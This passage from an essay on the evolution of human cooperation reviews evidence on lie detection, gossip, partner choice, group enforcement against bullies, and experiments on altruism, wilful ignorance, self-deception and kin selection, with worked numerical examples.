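To test this, Cosmides and colleagues invented a tribal law requiring anyone who did a certain activity to tie a piece of red volcanic rock round one ankle. They changed only the activity and gave each version to 25 students. When the activity was going out at night, which students enjoy, 80% chose the right cards, compared with 52% for staying at home and 44% for taking out the garbage. All three versions are laws about what people may do, so if the critics were right, students should have done equally well on each.

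The experiment is good evidence that benefits matter, but the critics may be partly right. Even the lowest score, 44%, is well above the 5 to 30% typical of descriptive rules, so some of the improvement may come just from treating the rule as a law. Students also did well, at 72%, when, in the story, taking out the garbage was dangerous and the rock gave protection. Cosmides and colleagues attribute this to a separate ability to reason about hazards, citing brain damage that impairs reasoning about exchange but not about precautions.

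This dispute matters less here than the fact that the information on the cards is always accurate, whereas a real cheat tries to hide the evidence. The experiments show that people know which facts would expose a cheat, and a specialised ability would suggest that cheating was a lasting problem for our ancestors. But the experiments don't measure how often people can get those facts, so an 80% score on the task doesn't correspond to an *m* of 0.2.

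### Could equal judges have kept people honest?

The lie-detection results raise a serious objection to the idea that people became honest because their judges were as clever as they were. The judges and liars in these experiments were often students at the same university, so they were closely matched in ability. Yet the judges missed more than half of the lies. If our ancestors were no better at detecting each other's lies, equal ability can't have been enough to keep people honest face to face.

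Bond and DePaulo suggest that liars and judges may have reached a balance. If liars were much better, people would tell the truth less often, and if judges were much better, few people would try to lie. This fits an arms race between equals, so poor accuracy doesn't show that judges never improved. But honest agents are no better off, because mimics benefit from a high false-acceptance rate whatever its cause.

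There is only weak evidence that laboratory lies are hard to detect because little is at stake. In experiments that varied the liars' motivation, judges were slightly better at detecting lies by people who had more reason to succeed. But across all studies, accuracy was 53.9% with motivated speakers and 53.4% with unmotivated ones. Motivated speakers looked less honest even when they were telling the truth, perhaps because they worried about not being believed. High stakes may produce physical signs that people can't see when they choose a partner. In a trust game where players could earn up to $530, nearly all promised to cooperate and about three in ten broke their promise. Measurements of stress hormones and sweating predicted who would cooperate with 86% accuracy.

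The judges were also mostly strangers to the people they judged, whereas our ancestors often dealt with people they knew. Familiarity helps a little. In direct comparisons, judges who had already seen or heard a speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not, but they were also more inclined to believe the speaker. Studies of long-term acquaintances have found about the same accuracy as studies of strangers. In the cooperation experiments, people who already knew each other predicted perfectly in one study and no better than chance in another, but both groups were small.

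Critics also object that judges in these studies usually cannot talk to the liar. *How private is private information?* makes this criticism and describes an experiment in which buyers met sellers who sometimes had a reason to mislead them. The buyers did better than chance, but being able to question the seller made no clear difference. Bond and DePaulo likewise found that people talking to a liar were no better at detecting the lie than people watching the conversation, and were more likely to believe what they heard.

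A much stronger reply is that people often have more time to discover a lie than these experiments allow. Half of the statements in Bond and DePaulo's collection lasted less than about 52 seconds, and judges had to decide at once. When researchers ask people how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention anything the liar did while telling it. They usually learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. A hunter who claims to have caught nothing may be believed that evening and still be caught when a neighbour finds the bones. People can therefore be poor at detecting a lie when they hear it and much better at finding out later who lied. We can't tell from these reports how much better, however, because people can describe only the lies they discovered.

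Practised liars may also be rare. People vary widely in how often they lie, and Levine thinks that a small number tell a large share of all lies. Experiments hide this difference by making everyone lie, even people who rarely do, so judges can't use a speaker's past record. If most mimics lie often, their neighbours will have many chances to catch them, even if each lie has a good chance of succeeding. For example, if each lie independently has a 10% chance of coming to light later, someone who tells 20 lies has an 88% chance of being exposed at least once.

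That protection is weakest against mimics who rarely lie and do so only when they stand to gain a lot. Bond and DePaulo suggest that even successful liars will tend to lose in the long run, because victims who discover the lie will shun them and tell others. Shunning the liar protects only the victim, so a mimic who can move on to new partners will lose much less unless the victim's warning reaches those partners first.

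## How groups judge individuals

Neighbours can act on a discovery they did not make when a victim warns them. People in a small community compare what they have seen of one another over the years, so a mimic has to fool all of them, not just one stranger. Such a group can judge well even if each member judges badly, but only if the members make different mistakes.

### Adding up weak judgments

Suppose that any one observer passes a caring person 61% of the time and a mimic 53% of the time, the rates at which judges in lie-detection experiments believed truths and lies. A single pass is therefore almost no evidence that someone cares. But suppose that 100 observers judge each person independently, and the group accepts anyone who gets at least 57 passes. Caring people average 61 passes and mimics 53, and chance typically shifts the total by about five. The group therefore accepts about 82%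 of caring people but only about 24% of mimics.

| Independent observations | Passes needed | Caring people accepted | Mimics accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 53% | 1.15 |
| 25 | 15 | 63% | 31% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 57 | 82% | 24% | 3.4 |
| 400 | 228 | 95% | 6% | 16 |

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma calculation, honest agents needed a ratio of 2. One observer falls far short of that, but 25 independent observations just reach it.

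Pooling works because the gap between the two average totals grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. No observer has to become more perceptive. The observations can also come from fewer people, such as ten neighbours who each see the person on ten occasions.

The gain disappears if the observers all make the same errors. If all 100 watch the same performance and react to it in the same way, the group accepts 61% of caring people and 53% of mimics, just as one judge would. Even a weak correlation between errors greatly reduces the gain. If the errors of any two observers have a correlation of *r*, then *n* observers are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* at 0.1, 100 observers are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more observers can never raise that number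 above ten.

Observers also make the same errors when some mimics are more convincing than others. Suppose half of all mimics are charming and pass 61% of the time, as often as caring people do, while the other half are clumsy and pass 45% of the time. The average is still 53%. A group of 100 observers will reject about 99% of the clumsy mimics but accept 82% of the charming ones, so about 42% of all mimics get in. More observers won't help, because the group will still accept charming mimics as often as it accepts caring people.

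Members of a community often share errors, such as the mistaken belief that liars avoid eye contact. Someone who only pretends to be prosocial can also mislead many observers at once by being generous at feasts, where everyone is watching. An extra observer is therefore most useful if they see the person in a different setting, preferably one where the person isn't trying to impress anybody.

### Memory and gossip

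The simplest way to collect observations is to remember past dealings. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) describes a study in which 122 secondary-school students played an anonymous Dictator Game, where one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say. The students then guessed what their classmates had done. Their guesses were better than chance, and more accurate for friends and classmates they disliked than for the rest.

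The more generous students also tended to be friends with one another. Since people often expect others to behave as they do, this may explain part of the students' accuracy about friends. It can't easily explain their accuracy about classmates they disliked.

Gossip lets people draw on everyone else's dealings with a person as well as their own memories. Baumard and colleagues cite many studies which found that hunter-gatherers constantly exchange information about others. Gossip also means that a mimic can lose the trust of a whole community through a single exposed betrayal.

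*Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* points out that people often lie or exaggerate in gossip to manipulate others, but almost all models and experiments assume that gossip is honest. Many of the experiments test only the threat of gossip, or give participants no reason to lie. They show that accurate gossip can support cooperation, but not that ordinary gossip is accurate enough to do so. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* distinguishes gossip that warns others about a cheat from gossip that raises the speaker's standing at someone else's expense, which can spread false information. Mimics could use the second kind to win partners from caring rivals.

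*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* examines how listeners can protect themselves by comparing reports. Comparing reports helps only if they have separate origins. If ten people repeat one rumour, a listener who counts it as ten observations instead of one will be far too confident.

Fear of retaliation may also restrain gossipers. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes gossip as an easy way to punish free-riders that becomes risky if the target finds out who was talking. In a small community, this risk should discourage malicious lies, but also true warnings about powerful people.

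Some facts about a person are more useful than others for judging them. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) asked subjects to choose between a generous and a mean way of splitting money. Only some knew that their choice might matter in a later game, where another player would decide whether to trust them. Before that game, some subjects could reveal or conceal their true choice, while others could make any claim about it, true or false.

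Players trusted generous people most when those people had not known that their generosity would count and the players could be sure it was real. Ungenerous subjects lied about their choice when they could, and then proved untrustworthy. A neighbour's report of what someone did when they had no reason to impress anyone is therefore better evidence of trustworthiness than the person's own account or a public gift.

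### Leaving a bad partner

People who learn that a partner is unreliable can leave. Baumard and colleagues contrast this "partner choice" with "partner control", in which two individuals are stuck with each other and can answer cheating only by cheating back. Their example of partner choice is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger "client" fish but sometimes cheats by eating the client's mucus. The client then swims to another cleaner, so the first cleaner loses a client without the client needing to punish it.

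The threat of losing future business has also kept human traders honest. Medieval European merchants, Jewish jewellers in New York and Chinese middlemen in South Asia all exchanged valuable goods without binding institutions.

Leaving is also easy in many hunter-gatherer societies. The Hadza of Tanzania constantly join and leave camps, often without admitting that a quarrel was the reason. An Inuit who disliked someone might rebuild his igloo at the far end of the camp or move to another settlement. This freedom could also help cheats, but the anthropologist Christoph von Fürer-Haimendorf found that a man among the Chenchu of India usually had only two or three other groups to join, and if he was notorious for antisocial behaviour, none might keep him for long.

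Partner choice can restrain someone much stronger than the judge. Suppose two hunters can catch 10 units of meat together, and each could get 5 by hunting with somebody else. A strong hunter who offers less than 5 will hunt alone, however easily he could win a fight. This protection fails if he can stop people from leaving. It also fails if they have no real alternatives, because a bad deal is then better than none and he can impose almost any terms.

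### Why being moral may be the safest way to seem moral

A selfish person could behave well only when others are watching. Baumard and colleagues argue that having a real moral sense is safer. Sperber and Baumard (2012) discuss this view at greater length. A calculating person will sometimes wrongly conclude that nobody is watching, as Heintz and colleagues also noted, and gossip makes that mistake far more damaging.

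Gossip could turn cheating from a net gain into a net loss. Suppose someone gains 2 by cheating when they think no one can see them, but they are wrong about that once in 50 times. If exposure ends one partnership worth 40, the average loss per attempt is 0.8, which is less than the gain. If gossip ends ten such partnerships, the average loss is 8, which is more than the gain.

People can be judged badly for weighing a decision, even when they make the choice others approve of. Baumard and colleagues describe an experiment by Philip Tetlock and others about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Subjects were most positive about an administrator who quickly chose the boy, and hesitation provoked moral outrage even if the administrator eventually chose him. When the choice was between two boys' lives, subjects preferred an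 administrator who took a long time. People therefore seem to judge whether someone's hesitation fits the decision.

The argument is weaker when the mimic rarely makes mistakes. In the example above, a cheat who misjudged the risk only once in 500 times would lose an average of 0.8 even with gossip, so cheating would again bring a net gain. A mimic who could estimate these risks accurately would behave well whenever exposure was likely and cheat otherwise. Gossip can therefore make up for judges who seldom catch anyone, but only if the mimic misjudges the risk often enough.

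Baumard and colleagues also explain how a moral disposition could spread from a single mutant. In the calculation based on Gauthier's work, rare honest agents died out because they seldom met one another. Baumard and colleagues assume that selfish people already cooperate, because anyone who offers unfair terms loses partners. Someone who is fair even when it isn't in their interest is then a more attractive partner, and benefits without having to find others of the same kind. The explanation requires judges who can tell such a person from a selfish one who has been behaving well.

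They expect the evolved motive to be a concern for fairness. They point out that a person willing to sacrifice partners for the greater good would make a bad partner, even if some philosophers might admire that willingness. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, replies that mutual advantage explains only part of morality and that people also compete to be desirable partners, which could lead them to give more than a fair share. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, objects that human fairness characteristically sets merit aside to help those in need. If Warneken is right, partner choice may better explain why we keep our side of a bargain than why we help people who have little to offer in return.

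### Helping without checking the price

People tend to admire a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and to be wary of one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a model called the envelope game. In each round, the first player receives an envelope stating how much they could gain by defecting. They can look inside before deciding whether to cooperate, or decide without looking. The second player sees whether they looked and what they did, then ends or continues the relationship.

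Suppose cooperation brings each player 1 per round and the relationship has an 80% chance of surviving each round if nobody ends it. The relationship is then worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to the first player. Defecting brings the first player 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 12 in the remaining one, and each defection reduces the second player's payoff by 12.

A first player who looks and finds a temptation of 12 will take it, because the relationship is worth only 5. Even if this player cooperates in all the other rounds, the second player averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3 per round and would be better off alone, so the second player should leave anyone who looks. A first player who doesn't look can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 from defecting, which is less than 5, and so does better by cooperating.

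In general, players can sustain cooperation without looking at what they would gain by defecting if the relationship is worth more than the *average* temptation. If looking is acceptable, the relationship has to be worth more than the *largest* temptation. This suggests a way to tell a reliable partner from a mimic who behaves well for years while waiting for a big enough prize. A record of small favours can't distinguish the two, but a habit of not considering the gain may.

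Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that learn or evolve, starting from random mixtures of strategies. Cooperation without looking often emerged, but it lasted only if enough second players ended the relationship when the first player looked. Populations could always end up in distrust instead, with everyone defecting or leaving. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the same idea to a game without repeated rounds.

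The model assumes that the second player can see whether the first has looked. Real people leave some clues when they deliberate, such as a slow answer or a stammer, but a mimic who has worked out beforehand what they would lose by helping can answer immediately. Hoffman and colleagues think their model allows for authentic altruists, who think only of the benefit to others. A person who follows a strict rule, or who helps out of habit, would do just as well in the game.

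*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments. In one, subjects chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long subjects considered the cost. Subjects were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more, and these cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

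Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2024, and records it as a failure. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which subjects could help the victim of an unfair exchange. Helping would cost between nothing and 10 pence, and subjects could check the exact amount first. The subjects then played a trust game with an observer.

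As Jordan and colleagues had found, helpers who did not check the cost of helping were more trustworthy in that game, but evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. Whether observers do so matters for evolution because a sign of good character benefits its owner only if judges respond to it. Punishers who did not check the cost of punishing a cheat were no more trustworthy than those who did.

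### Joining forces against the strong

Some people are too dangerous for one person to leave or criticise, but a group can still restrain them. Suppose that a bully inflicts 12 units of harm on his attackers, who share it equally, and that each member of the community gains 2 units if he stops. One attacker would lose far more than they gained, six would break even, and 24 would each suffer only 0.5 units of harm. Getting everyone to act together is difficult because nobody wants to move first and each person would do best to let the others fight. Language helps people agree on a plan, and they can think less of anyone who doesn't join in.

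The anthropologist Christopher Boehm made alliances among subordinates central to his account of human evolution, notably in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). Chimpanzees live under dominant males, while mobile hunter-gatherers usually have no one who can give orders to the other adult men. Boehm thought that humans still had the desire to dominate, but that potential subordinates had joined forces to dominate anyone who tried to rule them. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy".

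In Boehm's broad survey of ethnographies, groups responded to bullies and self-important leaders with criticism, ridicule, disobedience, expulsion and occasionally killing. Richard Lee documented a well-known example of the mildest response among the !Kung of the Kalahari. When a hunter killed a large animal, the others insulted the meat so that he would not become arrogant.

David Erdal and Andrew Whiten proposed in 1994 that equality could result from many individuals each refusing to be dominated, without a coalition that ruled from below. A mobile life with little stored wealth may also contribute to equality, because it leaves a would-be ruler with little to control. Because the ethnographies describe recent societies, we cannot use them to determine when people first formed such coalitions or how often they did.

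The primatologist Richard Wrangham gives killing a much larger role. In his 2019 book *The Goodness Paradox*, he proposes that humans domesticated themselves. The essay *AI, Pinocchio, and the Evolution of Conscience* summarises his theory. Language and weapons let less aggressive men safely plan to punish or execute a violent bully. Over thousands of generations, this reduced hot-tempered "reactive" aggression but preserved planned "proactive" aggression, which the executioners needed. In this account, conscience evolved to keep people out of trouble with the dominant coalition.

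Wrangham's evidence includes reports of small societies that killed persistently violent men. He also compares the skeletons of modern and earlier humans. Modern humans have smaller faces and brow ridges, and domestic animals differ from their wild ancestors in somewhat similar ways. In a Soviet experiment, foxes bred for tameness also developed features such as floppy ears and patchy coats, which suggested that selection against aggression could change the body too.

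In 2019, however, Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced those foxes to Canadian fur farms and argued that some of the traits predated the experiment. Human faces could also have become smaller for other reasons, and nobody knows how often prehistoric groups executed people. Even if Wrangham is right, execution would mainly have removed men who could not control their tempers. A calm mimic who hid his selfishness would have been in much less danger, and might have helped carry out the executions.

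Boyd puts more weight on culture. According to the essay, he thinks people acquire norms by imitating the majority and those with prestige, while punishment helps control violators. Cooperative groups then favour individuals who learn norms easily. Norms that began as external rules become "internalised", so people want to follow them and want others to follow them too. Boyd gives violence a smaller part than Wrangham does, though both regard fear of punishment and exclusion as central to how conscience arose.

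Boyd can point to how much cooperation varies between cultures. He and other researchers had people in 15 small-scale societies play bargaining games for money, and found large differences in what people offered and accepted. With Sarah Mathew, he found that Turkana herders in Kenya raise large raiding parties without a central authority and punish cowards and deserters. This is good evidence that people learn norms and enforce them together. It is weaker evidence that they internalise those norms, because someone who feared the neighbours would follow them too.

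The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that there was little evidence outside the laboratory of individuals making sacrifices to punish strangers, as subjects do in many experiments. This is less of a problem for explanations based on joint punishment, which spreads the burden, or on gossip and avoidance, which require little sacrifice.

Group enforcement can also reward contributions that benefit nobody. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people infer who is trustworthy from what they contribute, so even these contributions, which include some displays of loyalty, can win trust. Groups can misjudge their punishers too. In the experiments in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, paying punishers undermined cooperation, yet subjects chose to play with paid punishers and lost money as a result. When researchers described the game to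 286 other people, 63% expected the paid punisher to help, so consulting more of them would not have corrected the mistake.

If even part of Boehm's account is right, people restrained individuals who were stronger than any of them alone, so a judge did not strictly need to be as capable as the person judged. The group needed enough separate observations to recognise a threat and enough unity to act on it. The evidence is best for physical strength, since everyone can see who is a bully. To catch someone unusually clever, the group must pool its observations, which fails against a mimic who can find an error that all the observers share. But even the cleverest schemer in a band was human, so the neighbours could understand his tricks once they had found them out.

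## Whether selection produced real caring, better pretence or both

Judges who were hard to fool could have pushed human evolution towards real caring or pretence good enough to fool them. Psychologists and economists have tried to tell the two apart with experiments in which someone who cares would act differently from someone who only wants to look or feel good.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

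Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, so people who help may want to end the other person's suffering or only their own discomfort. The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades trying to separate these motives. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, he defends the hypothesis that sympathy, compassion and similar feelings for someone in need make people want that person's welfare for its own sake, which is caring in the strict sense.

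*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes his best-known test. Women watched on a screen as a fictitious student called Elaine seemed to receive electric shocks. Elaine seemed unusually sensitive to them, and the researchers asked each woman to take her place. Some would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could leave. The researchers also told half the women that Elaine shared their values and interests, to make them sympathise with her.

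A woman who mainly wants to end her own discomfort should help if she would otherwise have to keep watching, but leave if she can. A woman who wants Elaine's suffering to stop gains nothing by leaving. *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* gives the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from them | 18% | 64% |
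| Elaine seemed similar to them | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different from them, most women left if they could, and only two (18%) helped. When she seemed similar, nearly all the women helped even though they could leave. Each group had only 11 women, but the contrast is large.

Critics replied that sympathetic people might have selfish reasons to help that leaving would not remove, such as expecting to be haunted by the memory. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget a person in need, and sympathetic participants still helped. A 1986 experiment by Jim Fultz, Batson and others tested whether sympathetic people help because they worry more about what others would think of them. Sympathy increased helping even when nobody would find out who had helped. Batson describes a study by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in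 which help brought a short-term benefit but risked long-term harm. Participants who felt sympathy helped less, which is hard to explain if they only wanted the satisfaction of having helped.

The primatologist Frans de Waal raised a different objection in a published exchange with Batson. De Waal thinks empathy makes another's situation partly our own, so the distinction between helping oneself and helping someone else matters less than Batson supposes. Batson answered that we can feel for someone without sharing their feelings, as when we feel for an accident victim who is unconscious and feels nothing.

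Batson admits that nobody can rule out every selfish explanation, because critics can always think of another. But each new explanation has to account for more results than the last, and together the experiments are good evidence that people sometimes really care. They are weaker evidence about how often caring guides behaviour, because the researchers made sure participants saw someone in obvious need. Sympathy also does not always make people more generous. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019), people did not give more in a Dictator Game after an exercise in taking the recipient's perspective.

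### Avoiding the facts

People often help strangers even when they have nothing to gain, which looks like evidence of caring. *Why humans might help strangers* gives the example of charitable donations, which usually go to people the donor will never meet. Many people also give money to a stranger in anonymous Dictator Games, and *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* points out that kinship, repayment and reputation can't explain these gifts.

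Dana, Weber and Kuang, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), tested whether givers really want the other person to do well. Each subject chose between two options that paid the following amounts in dollars, with the subject's own payment first:

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
| Option B | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |

When subjects knew that their interests conflicted with the other person's, 74% gave up a dollar so that the other person got four more. In another version, subjects knew their own payments but not whether their interests conflicted. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% never did. In this version, when interests did conflict, only 37% of subjects chose the generous option.

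A caring person should not behave this way. Suppose a subject values each outcome at their own payment plus *s* times the other person's. If interests conflict, option B is worth 5 + 5*s* and option A is worth 6 + *s*, so the subject should choose B if *s* is above 1/4. A subject who takes A without looking can expect 6 + 3*s*. One who looks, and then chooses B only if interests conflict, can expect 5.5 + 5*s*, so looking is also better if *s* is above 1/4. Anyone who cares enough to give up the dollar should also want to click the button.

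Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people had stayed ignorant only because they hadn't bothered to click. Their subjects had to open one of two folders, so finding out took no more effort than staying ignorant. Even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Generous choices still fell from 78% to 22%, though only 27 people made the choices. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when everyone had it.

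Not everyone who stays ignorant is looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, note that some people are inattentive, and a few avoid the information so that it won't tempt them to be selfish. The share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies and depended on details such as which option was the default. But people look more readily when the answer is less likely to make them feel obliged to help, which suggests that many who don't look are avoiding the obligation.

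Nobody could trace the choices in Larson and Capra's experiment, so these people seem to have been protecting their opinion of themselves. Their behaviour fits the motive Heintz and colleagues describe, a wish to think well of oneself, better than it fits caring. It also fits an internalised norm of fairness that people feel bound by only when they know it applies.

The evidence that people care about others is compatible with the evidence that they use excuses not to help. Batson's participants had already seen Elaine suffer when they decided whether to leave, whereas people in the hidden-payment experiments could avoid learning whether anyone would lose out. The same person might care once they feel sympathy and still prefer not to find out who needs help.

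### Believing one's own pretence

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers argue that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A conscious liar may give signs of lying and needs mental effort to keep the story straight. Someone who believes the false story avoids both problems, and victims who discover the truth may be more forgiving.

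Hard-to-fool judges could therefore have produced people who sincerely but wrongly believe they care. Michael Shermer starts from a similar premise in *Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Scientific American, 2012) but is more optimistic. He argues that people in small bands would have unmasked fake morality, so a person had to be good "by believing it yourself and acting accordingly".

People can believe that they are good without acting accordingly. A hunter might sincerely consider himself generous but always find a reason to keep that day's catch. He would convince judges who look for signs of insincerity in his face and voice, but not judges who remember how much meat he shared. Selection by the first kind of judge could favour self-deception as readily as caring. Judges who keep track of behaviour would favour caring more strongly, or at least habits of sharing that do not lapse whenever there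 is an excuse.

Most of the direct evidence for the theory concerns confidence. In an experiment that van der Weele and Schwardmann describe in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, people became more confident when they had a chance to profit by persuading others, and their confidence made them more persuasive. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring good news.

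Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, objected that von Hippel and Trivers had relied too much on indirect arguments and that many psychological findings contradicted them. Later experiments partly meet his demand for direct tests, but they study people who overestimate their performance on a test, which is quite different from believing that one is kind.

Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts that an arms race between liars and judges could produce self-deception, but thinks psychologists apply the idea too freely. For Pinker, self-deception requires the mind to hold both an accurate belief and a false one, and to keep the accurate one from the part that deals with other people. Overconfidence alone does not show this, since a person may simply be wrong, just as a faulty thermostat gives a wrong reading without deceiving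 itself.

In lie-detection experiments, judges did little better than guessing, so most conscious liars seem to give away little. If our ancestors were no better at spotting lies, self-deception would have done little to help them deceive others in a single conversation. It might have helped more in a long relationship, where someone pretending to care would have to keep it up for years.

### Psychopathy as a rare strategy

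Psychopaths feel little sympathy or remorse, but they can be charming, and many understand other people well. De Waal describes the fraudster Bernie Madoff as a psychopath who could take other people's perspective and see what they wanted but had no emotional interest in them.

The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that psychopathy is partly an inherited cheating strategy that selection keeps rare. Like the deceivers in McNally and Jackson's second model, psychopaths would do well only while they were too rare to make others wary. In studies that use the standard clinical checklist, around 1% of adults are classed as psychopaths, while looser measures give higher figures.

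This low figure is compatible with human judges being poor at spotting mimics. In the calculation based on Gauthier's work, a population with 1% mimics is in balance when the false-acceptance rate, *m*, is about 0.499, and one with 5% mimics when *m* is about 0.494. In both cases judges accept about half of the mimics they meet. The frequency of mimics depends on how common they must become before people are suspicious enough to bring *m* down to that level.

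Psychopathy might not be a strategy. It could result from harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, or partly from upbringing. The checklist behind the 1% figure also relies partly on a history of impulsive and antisocial behaviour, so the figure misses many patient, well-behaved mimics, who matter most here.

Psychopaths provide some evidence that sympathy affects how most people act. If ordinary people were kind only because they calculated that it benefited them, a person who lacked sympathy but could calculate just as well should behave in much the same way. Psychopaths often behave very differently. Their impulsiveness explains part of this difference, but probably not all of it.

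### Competing under cover of cooperation

The social scientist Jonathan Goodman argues in his 2025 book *Invisible Rivals*, which he summarises in *To Cheat Is Human*, that hidden selfishness is not confined to a small minority. He accepts that our ancestors tried to get rid of free-riders, but thinks this mainly made free-riders better at hiding. Their most important tool was language, which let them disguise selfish acts as cooperative ones. His "invisible rivals" are the people who hide their self-interest best, "perhaps even from themselves".

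Goodman thinks that in some parts of ancestral life, people found it harder to hide what they had. Groups could pool food and tools because everyone could see who had them, whereas people today can hide or misrepresent much of their wealth. He therefore expects exposing free-riders to do more good than punishing them.

According to the University of Cambridge, Goodman's models show that many individuals may cooperate only because they have no opportunity to do otherwise. We therefore can't learn from models of punishment what the cooperators want. This is a strong objection to inferring that people care about others because they usually behave well, but it also prevents us from inferring that well-behaved people are secretly selfish. To find out, we need cases where people could act selfishly without anyone knowing. In these cases, some people still help and others look for excuses.

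Goodman's account is a plausible outcome of an arms race, but it is hard to test because successful cheats leave little evidence. He does not claim that everyone is selfish underneath, and he told Darwin College that people have "the capacity, not instinct, to be moral". Batson's results suggest that at least one moral motive is more spontaneous than a capacity, since sympathy made nearly all his participants willing to take electric shocks for a stranger.

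### Relatives and shared child care

Even if people do care, selection by judges may not be the cause. The clearest alternative is kin selection. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* is greater than *k*, where *r* is their relatedness, *b* is the relative's gain and *k* is the helper's loss. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so the gene can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. For first cousins *r* is 1/8, so the gain has to be more than eight times the loss.

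Kin selection can explain most of the care that people show their children and siblings without any detection of mimics, because helpers need some way of recognising their relatives but don't have to judge anyone's motives. It explains much less about how people treat the rest of their camp. In 2011 Kim Hill and colleagues reported on 32 hunter-gatherer societies and found that most members of a typical band were not close genetic relatives. Assortative matching could favour some cooperation among them without anyone judging motives, but the motive in Alger and Weibull's model is a moral principle, not affection.

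Batson thinks that sympathy for strangers began as parental care, which people can extend to anyone who seems vulnerable. He and his colleagues tested this in 2005 by asking women students to read about a volunteer helping "Kayla" to recover from a badly broken leg. Kayla was a fellow student, a small child, an adult dog or a puppy, depending on the version. The women then rated their sympathy from 1 to 7:

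| Kayla | Average sympathy |
|---|---|
| Student aged 20 | 4.25 |
| Child aged 3 | 5.42 |
| Adult dog | 5.22 |
| Puppy | 4.84 |

The women felt least sympathy for the person most like themselves, which suggests that sympathy does not depend on similarity. The high rating for the child fits Batson's theory, but under that theory we would also expect more sympathy for the puppy than for the adult dog. The women also only reported their feelings and did not have to give anything up.

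De Waal finds the parental origin convincing but argues that the wider use of the mechanism still needs an advantage of its own, because selection would act against a mechanism that evolved for children if using it on unrelated adults lowered a person's fitness. Batson replies that the wider use could persist without such an advantage as long as selection did not act strongly against it. Parental care can explain where the feeling came from, and perhaps why people pity an injured dog, without any role for judges. Whether it can also explain costly help for unrelated adults depends on how often such help went unrewarded.

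Care may have spread beyond parents through shared child care, as the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy proposes. She argues that human mothers could not have raised such slow-growing children alone and relied on grandmothers, siblings, fathers and others to hold and feed them. People who already responded to other mothers' babies would then have found it easier to care about the rest of the group. Batson regards shared child care as an important step from parental care to concern for non-relatives.

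Comparisons with other primates support Hrdy. In 2014 Judith Burkart and colleagues tested human children and 14 other primate species with a device that let one individual deliver food to others without getting any itself. The best predictor of how often a species did so was how much its members shared the care of infants. Small-brained marmosets and tamarins, which share it extensively, did well, while chimpanzees did poorly. The marmoset and tamarin results are evidence against the idea that helpfulness requires clever judges, although delivering food does not prove that these animals care.

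Shared child care probably involved some judging in humans. A mother had to decide whom to trust with her baby, and Hrdy thinks selection favoured babies who could work out who was likely to look after them. But a baby is a far less capable judge than an adult, so if babies helped to make human adults more caring, they did so by attracting care rather than by seeing through pretence.

### Friends who are hard to replace

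Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, look for the origin of caring between unrelated adults in a problem similar to one in banking. Banks prefer to lend to people who don't need the money, because people in serious trouble are least likely to repay. Similarly, a hunter-gatherer needed help most when she was injured and least able to return it. If her companions helped only people who could repay them, they would abandon her.

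A person would be safer if her companions could not easily replace her. Suppose she alone speaks the neighbours' dialect, while another member of the camp brings in more food but has skills that several others share. Her companions may have more reason to save her than the other member, even though she normally contributes less. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that this is why people want to be valued as individuals and feel jealous when a newcomer has the same talents.

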